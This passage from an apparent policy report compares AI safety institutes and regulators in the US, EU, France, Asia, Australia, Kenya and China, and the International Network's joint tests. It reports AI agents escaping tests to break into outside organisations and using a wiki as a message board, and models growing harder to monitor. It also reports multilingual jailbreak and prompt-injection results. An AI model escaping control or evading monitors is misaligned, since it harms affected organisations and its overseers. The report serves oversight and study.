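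The federal centre's recent history is another reason to keep state powers. Within about a week of OpenAI's paper, White House officials had stopped the centre's public reports without needing a new law. They could not have cancelled California's reporting rules that way. States can also amend their laws when a new danger appears, while Congress has struggled to pass even one. According to Transformer, the Great American AI Act lost almost any chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats thought its preemption clause was too broad.

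Congress could instead adopt the common rules as a national minimum and let states require more. Or it could postpone preemption until the federal centre has shown it can evaluate the main frontier models on time and publish the results. Either option would give OpenAI less certainty than it wants, but states would not have to give up working laws for a federal one that has not been implemented.

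## The European Union: a central office for models and national authorities for uses

The European Union has divided AI oversight between central and national authorities by law, while Congress and the American states are still arguing about how to divide theirs. The EU's AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. National authorities supervise most AI products and uses. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

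The Act's preamble justifies central supervision of models as the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. Central supervision also keeps the 27 member states from competing for the same few specialists. National authorities, meanwhile, stay close to the places where people use the products. Elinor Ostrom found a similar division efficient in policing, where a few crime laboratories served many local departments.

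### Cases that fall between the two

When the same company makes a model and a product based on it, the AI Office supervises both. A developer such as OpenAI therefore doesn't have to deal with one authority for its model and 27 others for its chatbot. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

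The division is less clear when a product is built on another company's model. Suppose a small firm uses an OpenAI model to make a diagnostic assistant for hospitals. The national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model, but if the assistant gives dangerous advice, the fault could lie in either. The small firm can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the office grounds for an inquiry.

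A patient who wants compensation has less law to rely on, because the EU shelved its planned rules on AI liability. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that nobody knows who is ultimately responsible when a model causes harm after its developer has sold it (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

National authorities will also have much less to enforce than the AI Office until the rules for high-risk AI systems take effect. Amendments to the Act postponed these rules to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

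### The safety unit, the panel and the contractors

The AI Office employs about 125 people, but only some of them test models or study severe risks. Others work on copyright, guidance and helping businesses adopt AI. Ziosi and colleagues identify Unit A3 as the part of the office whose role resembles a safety institute's. The unit is probably smaller than the British institute, which has about 100 staff and no law to enforce.

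A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities. It can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio is a member. The Commission has also named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

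The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. They can work through the developer's programming interface or, if necessary, examine the source code. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Developers hire external evaluators too. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Act requires companies to do this for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of these evaluators, and plans another for January 2027 on evaluators embedded in companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about what such evaluators should see, when a company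 may delay publication, and whether a regulator could grade the evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic spent the autumn negotiating several of these points privately with evaluators, who would have a stronger position in future negotiations if there were a public standard.

### The powers in force since August

The Commission gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. These range from requests for information to recalls and large fines.

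| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Requests to over 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test a model, or have experts test it, and demand access | None announced |
| Correct or restrict (Article 93) | Order a developer to comply or reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
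| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

If a developer's answers to a request are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the developer before ordering a restriction. The developer can then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can also fine a developer, without completing these steps first, for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

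The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, but losing the European market could cost it more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

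### What the Commission has done with them

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to model developers in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so he has probably seen the letters. They were titled "Simple request for information", though Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding.

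One set of questions covered safety, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the safety questions went to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, but AFP's count of over 30 requests in total fits Virkkunen's figures better.

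The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The AI Office had found the two American companies' voluntary disclosures about the summer's hacking incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report.

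On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

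The Commission may next open a formal investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing anonymous sources, that it planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but neither company appears in the accounts of the November questions or the planned proceedings.

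### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will face a legal problem, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the agents attacked other organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The answer also matters to Google, which said in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

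A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, object that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

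The Commission has a reasonable argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as releasing them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that reading, the Commission would not need to treat an escape as a kind of release. A company could answer that Article 55 does not apply to a model until the company puts it on the market. The courts may have to decide. Because a model can evidently do damage before it is on the market, a ruling against the Commission would leave a serious gap in the law.

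The Commission would also have to connect the incidents to Europe, and it has at least one fairly clear example. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

### Compulsory access, and what it may cost

The AI Office can demand access to a model, while the British institute can only ask for it. The difference has been smaller in practice. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. Most of that wait probably came before the Commission had its new powers, so it was not a full test of them. But a company facing an EU fine would still have to obey an order from its own government.

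By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Access was apparently negotiated, since the Commission said in December that it had only sent requests for information. The prospect of compulsory powers may have helped the negotiations, but nothing public confirms it.

Regulators with access to models must also decide what to look for. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Lena would have them disclose these choices under a public classification, without requiring any particular choice. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. In an open letter, three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they use. The groups seem right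 that the power to demand documents is of little use if nobody can tell whether the documents are accurate.

A common worry about having one body both test and regulate is that companies will become less candid, a possibility that CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* raised in 2024. So far the evidence is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but they did so just before the powers took effect and already knew the powers were coming.

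Virkkunen has since said that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press and that companies do not always know what their agents are doing, a problem that a reporting duty cannot fix. In the Graz case, OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The Commission received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay. The late disclosure of the Australian incident suggests that voluntary arrangements have not clearly done better.

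Formal questions change how companies answer. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative". Mondaq now advises developers to check every response thoroughly, because an incomplete or misleading one can lead to a fine. This should make the answers more accurate, but a company's lawyers will probably volunteer less information. The AI Office can partly make up for that through its whistleblower tool, which lets employees and contractors report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The tool could help staff at OpenAI who, if Balesni is right, are afraid to speak.

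METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and published its findings in August, whereas the Commission may take until January to open proceedings over the same attack. Some of the delay is unavoidable because the Commission, unlike METR, has to prepare a case that could survive in court. A regulator could still publish early technical findings while the legal case continues, as long as it did not prejudge the outcome.

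The AI Office was also slow to recruit at first. CFG found that the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano within 74 days, and the British one had published a progress report and recruited prominent researchers within 81 days. Benifei and Pandit still think the office has too few staff.

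The AI Office may have started slowly because the Commission built it out of existing departments and gave it the work of a safety institute afterwards. Its role as a regulator may not be the main cause, since the American centre has no regulatory duties and still has only about 30 people. CFG suggested moving the safety research to a new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. That might attract more researchers, but the AI Office would then depend on another body for the expertise it needs to judge developers' answers.

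### France's INESIA

Member states can also keep safety institutes of their own. France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI, INESIA, in January 2025. The government did not create a new agency for it, but joined four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
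- PEReN, a team of data specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for business jointly steer INESIA, France's AI evaluation and security institute. Inria and LNE had already worked together on an AI evaluation centre, which CFG lists as starting in July 2024. The centre's tasks included developing new tests and running regular evaluation campaigns.

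INESIA studies risks to national security, supports the enforcement of AI rules, and evaluates how well and how reliably models work. The AI Office cannot take over the national security work, because the AI Act does not cover it and member states do not share most of their secrets. ANSSI can compare a model's behaviour with the agency's knowledge of attacks on French networks. INESIA can also help French authorities check products, which is mostly outside the AI Office's remit.

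The work of INESIA and the AI Office overlaps in testing general-purpose models, especially for hacking ability. INESIA has no power under the Act to demand a model from its developer, so it would make sense for it to concentrate on models that anyone can download and those that companies share voluntarily. If it found a serious fault, it could pass the evidence to the AI Office, which could then require answers or order changes. Some duplication would be useful, because ANSSI's experience of real attacks may lead it to try methods that the Commission's contractors would not.

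Joining existing bodies saves money and gives an institute experienced staff from the start. But CFG found that institutes built from scratch generally moved faster. Singapore was an exception, as it redirected an existing centre and still red-teamed a frontier model early. The four French bodies also have other work, so if a dangerous model appeared suddenly, INESIA would need each of them to release staff.

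## Specialised and distributed institutes in Asia, Canada, Australia and Kenya

Canada, India and China built their institutes out of existing bodies, much as France did, while South Korea and Singapore placed theirs inside existing research organisations. Apart from China, none of the countries in this group has a developer to rival OpenAI or Anthropic. Their institutes mostly study foreign companies' models, so they have to find work that British and American testers are not already doing better.

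### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) said in a July presentation that twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in the institute. Its secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. This arrangement should help stop two ministries from giving the same company conflicting advice on how to test a product.

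Japan's Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the institute, some of whom also held posts at IPA or at Riken, a national research institute. The institute had received ¥380 million from a supplementary budget, or about £1.9 million at the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's document. The Cabinet Office complained that Japan has far less money and far fewer people than Britain or the United States. That is certainly true of Britain, but the American centre probably has only about 30 people too. The document also puts the British staff at over 200, including 90 experts, so the usual figure of about 100 may leave out support staff.

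In December 2025 the Japanese government planned to double the staff of its AI safety institute, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister has also spoken of expanding the institute to about 200 people.

So far the Japan AI Safety Institute has mainly produced guidance, including guides on what to evaluate in an AI system and how to red-team it. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, published in March 2026, describes this work. The Cabinet Office of Japan has outlined a further programme that would add testing tools for AI agents in fields such as health care and robotics, and benchmarks for fields such as law and public administration. The programme's stated goal is to raise private investment in AI, which is a somewhat different aim from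 making AI safer. The institute would hire private companies to do much of the work. A small secretariat can get a lot built that way, but it needs enough experts of its own to notice when a contractor has built a poor test.

Japan adopted a national AI plan in December 2025, then revised it after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A draft revision published in June gave the country's AI safety institute a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* adds that the institute would test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and would seek access to the newest ones through developers and foreign governments. The government would then use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software, which any country can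 do even if it has no frontier developer. The cabinet approved the revision on 14 July, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

### South Korea, Singapore, Canada and India

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. It could use the laboratory's existing engineers and computers. But the laboratory also develops AI, so the testers may sometimes have to criticise methods that their own colleagues use.

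Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. A government agency set up the centre with S$50 million in 2022, before it became the safety institute, so the grant is a poor guide to what Singapore now spends on testing frontier models. The institute's most distinctive work concerns the region's languages and cultures. In February 2025 Singapore's digital regulator, which funds the centre, published the results of an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, working in English and their own languages, tried to get culturally biased answers from several models. A team in London or San Francisco could not easily have done this alone and would probably have had different blind spots.

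Singapore can also work with partners that others find awkward. It has collaborated on red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it probably makes American organisations wary.

Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years. Much of the institute's work is done through research grants awarded by CIFAR, a research charity, while the National Research Council works on the government's own priorities. CIFAR also supports Britain's Alignment Project. Grants suit a country with many good AI researchers, few of whom want to become civil servants. They are less useful in an emergency, because a professor with a three-year grant has no duty to interrupt their research to test a new model.

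India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that divides work among universities and other partner institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe the Indian, Canadian and French institutes as networks of existing organisations. They note that neither India nor France mentioned the risk of losing control of advanced AI when announcing their institutes. India has good reasons to put other problems first, such as AI systems failing in Tamil or Bengali, and a network of universities can cover more languages than one laboratory. But India will depend on other countries for evidence about loss of control unless one of the institute's partners studies it.

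### Kenya

Kenya was the only African founding member of the International Network, and it joined without a safety institute. Kore and Dhawan relay a warning that poorer countries may become "token members" if they lack money and technical staff.

Kenya could contribute with a smaller budget than Britain's. A few Swahili-speaking testers with ordinary paid access to released models could look for safeguards that fail in Swahili and check how the models handle questions about Kenyan health services or elections. This would cost far less than building a simulated network for cyberattacks, and it would give Kenya findings to trade for other members' results.

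### Australia

Australia's institute, which began work in 2026, is partly meant to help existing regulators. The government has chosen to deal with AI through current laws on consumer protection, medical products, workplace safety and online safety. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave as assistant minister for technology, Charlton describes the institute as a central source of expertise for these regulators. This is sensible for a country of Australia's size. A medical regulator may need to know how the model behind a diagnostic tool tends to fail, but hiring specialists in this at every agency would be wasteful.

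The institute planned to recruit technical experts first so that they could begin assessing frontier models, according to planning papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Kate Conroy, a philosopher who led work on AI for the Royal Australian Air Force, now heads the institute. Some of her staff previously worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. The department's website lists the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and CSIRO (its national science agency) among the institute's technical partners.

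One of the institute's first projects, with the nonprofit Gradient Institute, examines what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compares the problem to city traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and still end up in a jam. False information or malicious instructions can likewise spread between agents without any single company seeing the whole system. The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers and policymakers understand such risks. The subject is well chosen, because researchers can study much of it with released models. The attack on Hugging Face has also made it seem less theoretical.

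The institute's obvious weakness is its funding, which is A$29.4 million over four years, while Britain has allocated about A$460 million to its own institute, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Britain has about two and a half times as many people, so it has allocated roughly six times as much per person. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended the institute at a Senate hearing and said it would have features comparable to those of its peers.

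| Country | Published sum | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.4 million | Four years, or about A$7.4 million a year |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, or C$10 million a year |
| Japan | ¥380 million | One supplementary budget |
| Singapore | S$50 million | The setup of the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 |

An Australian member of parliament argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that Britain gets early access to models because it funds its institute properly, and complained that Australia had no chance to test Mythos. His argument has some support, since some laboratories told CFG in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. But Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its larger budget. More funding would let Australia run more and better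 tests, but might not get it access to models.

### China's association

Unlike these countries, China has its own frontier developers. It also has several organisations that test models, but no single institute in charge of testing.

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists founding members including Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and think tanks close to the government. Several groups had been competing to become China's safety institute. Singer and colleagues think a coalition spared the government from choosing between them.

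They found in June 2025 that the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Little of this had changed by that October, according to the same researchers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers. The association calls itself China's counterpart to the safety institutes, but it does not fit the usual definition of a safety institute because its members do the testing.

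Its main public spokesperson has been Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. She said that the association had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this publicly. The association can therefore speak for China with some authority at meetings of experts and safety institutes, but it cannot commit the government to anything. By contrast, the AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in May 2026 is between the two governments, and China's foreign ministry announced it, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

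The association has published more statements than research. At its launch it called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause catastrophes. In July 2025 it reissued a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024 under an industry alliance, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second. AI Frontiers also reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments had yet fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

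Its members have produced more substantial work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that companies register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. If registration is voluntary, companies with the most worrying models can avoid being assessed.

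### The institutes in Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing has a municipal institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Its director, Zeng Yi, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. The institute appears to test Chinese models, and his group has published ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic risks and risks from autonomous agents.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing and develops its own models, the InternLM family, so it is better described as a national laboratory in Shanghai than as the city's safety institute. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks and covers Chinese more thoroughly than most Western platforms do.

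In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used the British institute's Inspect software, which makes the results easier to compare with British ones, although a flaw in the software could distort both countries' results.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour between the two cities. Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure, while Zeng's institute and researchers at Tsinghua work out which risks should be tested for and how to deal with them. The report collects observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and its contributors do not entirely agree on how much has changed. Alvin Graylin heard that regulators still use "safety" mainly to mean control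 of information, and that developers treat it as a matter of compliance. Paul Triolo saw a major change in thinking since the previous year's conference. Both could be right, since Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes.

The Shanghai laboratory's independence is hard to judge from outside. It builds models, receives government support and has commercial interests, and it may also evaluate its competitors. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new AI safety group at TC260, the national standards committee, alongside vice-chairs from several state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Zhou has used the position to call for more attention to frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results, so his influence may well be good.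 Still, the laboratory could help write a standard, build a model to meet it and test whether rival models meet it.

Outsiders can at least check some of the results, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. If the Shanghai laboratory reports that such a model refuses to help with chemical weapons, testers in London can download the model and test this themselves. They cannot find out which results the laboratory left out, or whether an official asked it to. Checking also depends on developers continuing to publish weights, and in July 2026 the Chinese authorities were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

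### Access, knowledge and staying power

None of these institutes can rely on seeing models before release. Japan's plan to seek access to the newest models suggests it did not have dependable access in mid-2026. Charlton says Australia's institute was testing frontier models in its first month, but he does not say whether any were unreleased. The agreements Australia signed with Britain and Canada in May cover methods, expertise and information about risks.

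Chinese testers and developers are under the same government, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

A smaller country is probably better off getting a partner's early findings than competing for the same access. But the partner may be unable to share everything, and it can lose access itself, as Britain did in September.

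These institutes do better at producing knowledge that others lack. Singapore's multilingual red-teaming is the clearest example, and India's network could do similar work on a larger scale. Japan's planned tests for robots and health care would also fill a gap. Australia's work on groups of agents is valuable, but a British or American team could do it just as well, so it adds more to the total amount of work worldwide than to its variety.

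South Korea's institute opened under President Yoon Suk Yeol and stayed in place after Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, won the presidency in June 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows the science minister to run such an institute but does not require it. Japan's institute has grown under its third prime minister, but all three came from the same party, so it is weaker evidence that an institute can outlast a change of government.

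A distributed institute's work may outlast its central office. If India or Canada closed that office, some universities would keep the people and methods they had gained, though they might also drop the work as soon as the grants ran out. China is unlikely to change its ruling party, but its leaders could lose interest in frontier risks. The association would have little to lose, since it has no known budget, while the Shanghai laboratory could keep building models and quietly test them less.

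### Institutes as tickets to meetings

Arguably, some countries created institutes mainly to get invited to international meetings. China's association is the strongest evidence for this. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a way to "take a seat at the table" after other countries had left China out of the International Network. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed the association largely to take part in global discussions.

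The best evidence against the objection is that five months after the launch, the Shanghai laboratory, one of the members, published tests that used methods close to those of foreign institutes and covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had previously studied much less. It might have done so anyway, since it was already evaluating models. But Singer and colleagues trace the association to Chinese experts who saw the British and American institutes and wanted a counterpart, which suggests that contact with foreign institutes can influence what happens in China.

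Japan is a second example, because its institute first planned to borrow tests and is now preparing to develop its own. Much of this is still only planned. Alarm over Mythos probably did more to prompt the change than any international meeting, but Japan already had an institute it could expand.

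## The International Network: shared methods and joint tests

China has no seat in the International Network, where most of the other institutes compare their methods. Members have published three joint exercises since 2024. These revealed less about dangerous models than about how easily competent laboratories can get different results from the same model. This finding is useful to the network because it cannot force anyone to use its tests and has to persuade people that they are sound.

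### A group without its own budget

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes, which roughly means dividing up the work and being able to use one another's tests. The statement set no specific goals. It only listed what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and exchanging evaluations, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the American think tank CSIS.

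Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part only through the EU, and Kenya joined later. When technical staff first met in San Francisco that November, the Network had ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The same ten were still members in mid-2026.

The members decide by consensus, or each government opts in to the projects it likes. CSIS described this as the default, since the Seoul Statement did not mention leadership or voting. It works well enough for research, because a government can stay out of projects it dislikes, but it would work badly for anything that all ten members had to do.

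In 2024 the Network had no secretariat or dedicated funding. British and American officials did most of the organising, and their governments paid for it. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network as more like a gathering of separate bodies than an organisation in its own right.

The Network also cannot make a company hand over a model. Adan and colleagues thought companies had shared models with the British and American governments largely because they operated in those countries and could be pressured there. They advised the Network not to seek early access as a group, because companies would be reluctant to show ten governments their most sensitive information and some members had weaker cybersecurity than others.

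### Proposals for a stronger Network

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed three kinds of membership:

- Core members would have an established institute, vote on decisions and lead working groups.
- Associate members would be countries new to the subject. They would join working groups and see some shared material, but would not vote.
- Observers could be companies, universities, international organisations or other countries, and would join particular projects.

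China could have joined as an associate member, or individual Chinese institutions as observers. A small secretariat would have had permanent staff from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and rotating staff from other core members. Members would eventually have shared the cost.

In a paper funded by Microsoft, CSIS recommended that the network choose a few achievable projects, agree on testing methods and meet about every six months. CSIS also wanted members that contributed more to have more say, and new members to show that they could contribute before joining.

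The Network has since done some of this. Members met in Vancouver in July 2025, in San Diego that December and in Seoul in mid-2026, which is close to the pace CSIS suggested. Their main focus is now common testing methods. Britain coordinates the group, a modest version of a secretariat. Companies and civil society groups attend some workshops, much as observers would, but the published membership lists show no tiers. It is unclear how much either paper influenced this, since a group of testers would probably have met and compared methods anyway.

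The lack of membership tiers has at least one advantage. With tiers, Kenya would probably have started without a vote, because it had no institute in 2024. It later wrote some of the tasks for a joint exercise and checked the results in Swahili, which no other member had offered to do.

### Different scores for the same model

| Exercise | Leaders | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages |
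| Second, first published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in 10 languages |
| Third, first published July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Japan | Four main models, unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in 9 languages, and hacking |

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names the leaders of the later exercises in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States did not take part in either exercise, although the hacking tests used some American software.

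In the pilot, three institutes gave the same school maths problems to Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Even so, Singapore's institute recorded a score of 89.9% and the American one 96.4%. The members knew the problems were too easy to reveal much about a frontier model, but they wanted to study the testing process, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

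The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting the final number. A tight limit can cut a model off before it finishes, and a poor extraction rule can mark a correct answer wrong. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with Britain's 94.8%. Singapore might never have found the problem if it had tested alone.

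The teams also used a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, to see whether the model would invent one. The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale that combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The American score was higher because that team chose to ask the model to reason and spent time improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones.

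Both approaches are legitimate. The higher score better indicates what a determined attacker could get out of a model, because an attacker would also refine the instructions, while the lower scores may be closer to what an ordinary user would see. Two governments could easily publish different kinds of score under the same name and appear to disagree.

The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to help design the tests.

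### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI models. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Another AI model, the "judge", decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. People who knew the language then assessed the responses themselves, and their decision was final where the two differed.

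On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In its own Japanese tests, Japan's institute found that attacks which slip hostile instructions into a prompt worked on one model 63.7% of the time, compared with 26.3% in English. A developer that tested only in English would have badly underestimated the risk to Japanese users. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

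The human checks were essential. People and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the Japanese institute's published breakdown of 800 responses, 400 from each model, people found 111 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 52 of them. It raised no false alarms, and the Japanese team thought it promising as a screening tool. That seems generous, because the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable responses, and a screening tool is mainly meant to avoid such misses.

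The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. It could also miss simpler failures. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. When asked for the password, it refused to reveal it but added that it was not "Delta012". The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret, even though the response contained the password.

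Human reviewers were also inconsistent. French and English reviewers disagreed about whether similar answers on defeating copyright protection were detailed enough to be useful. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese responses, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Native-speaking reviewers therefore also need to know which country's law applies. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers rather than from inconsistent reviewing.

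### When a model fails to do harm

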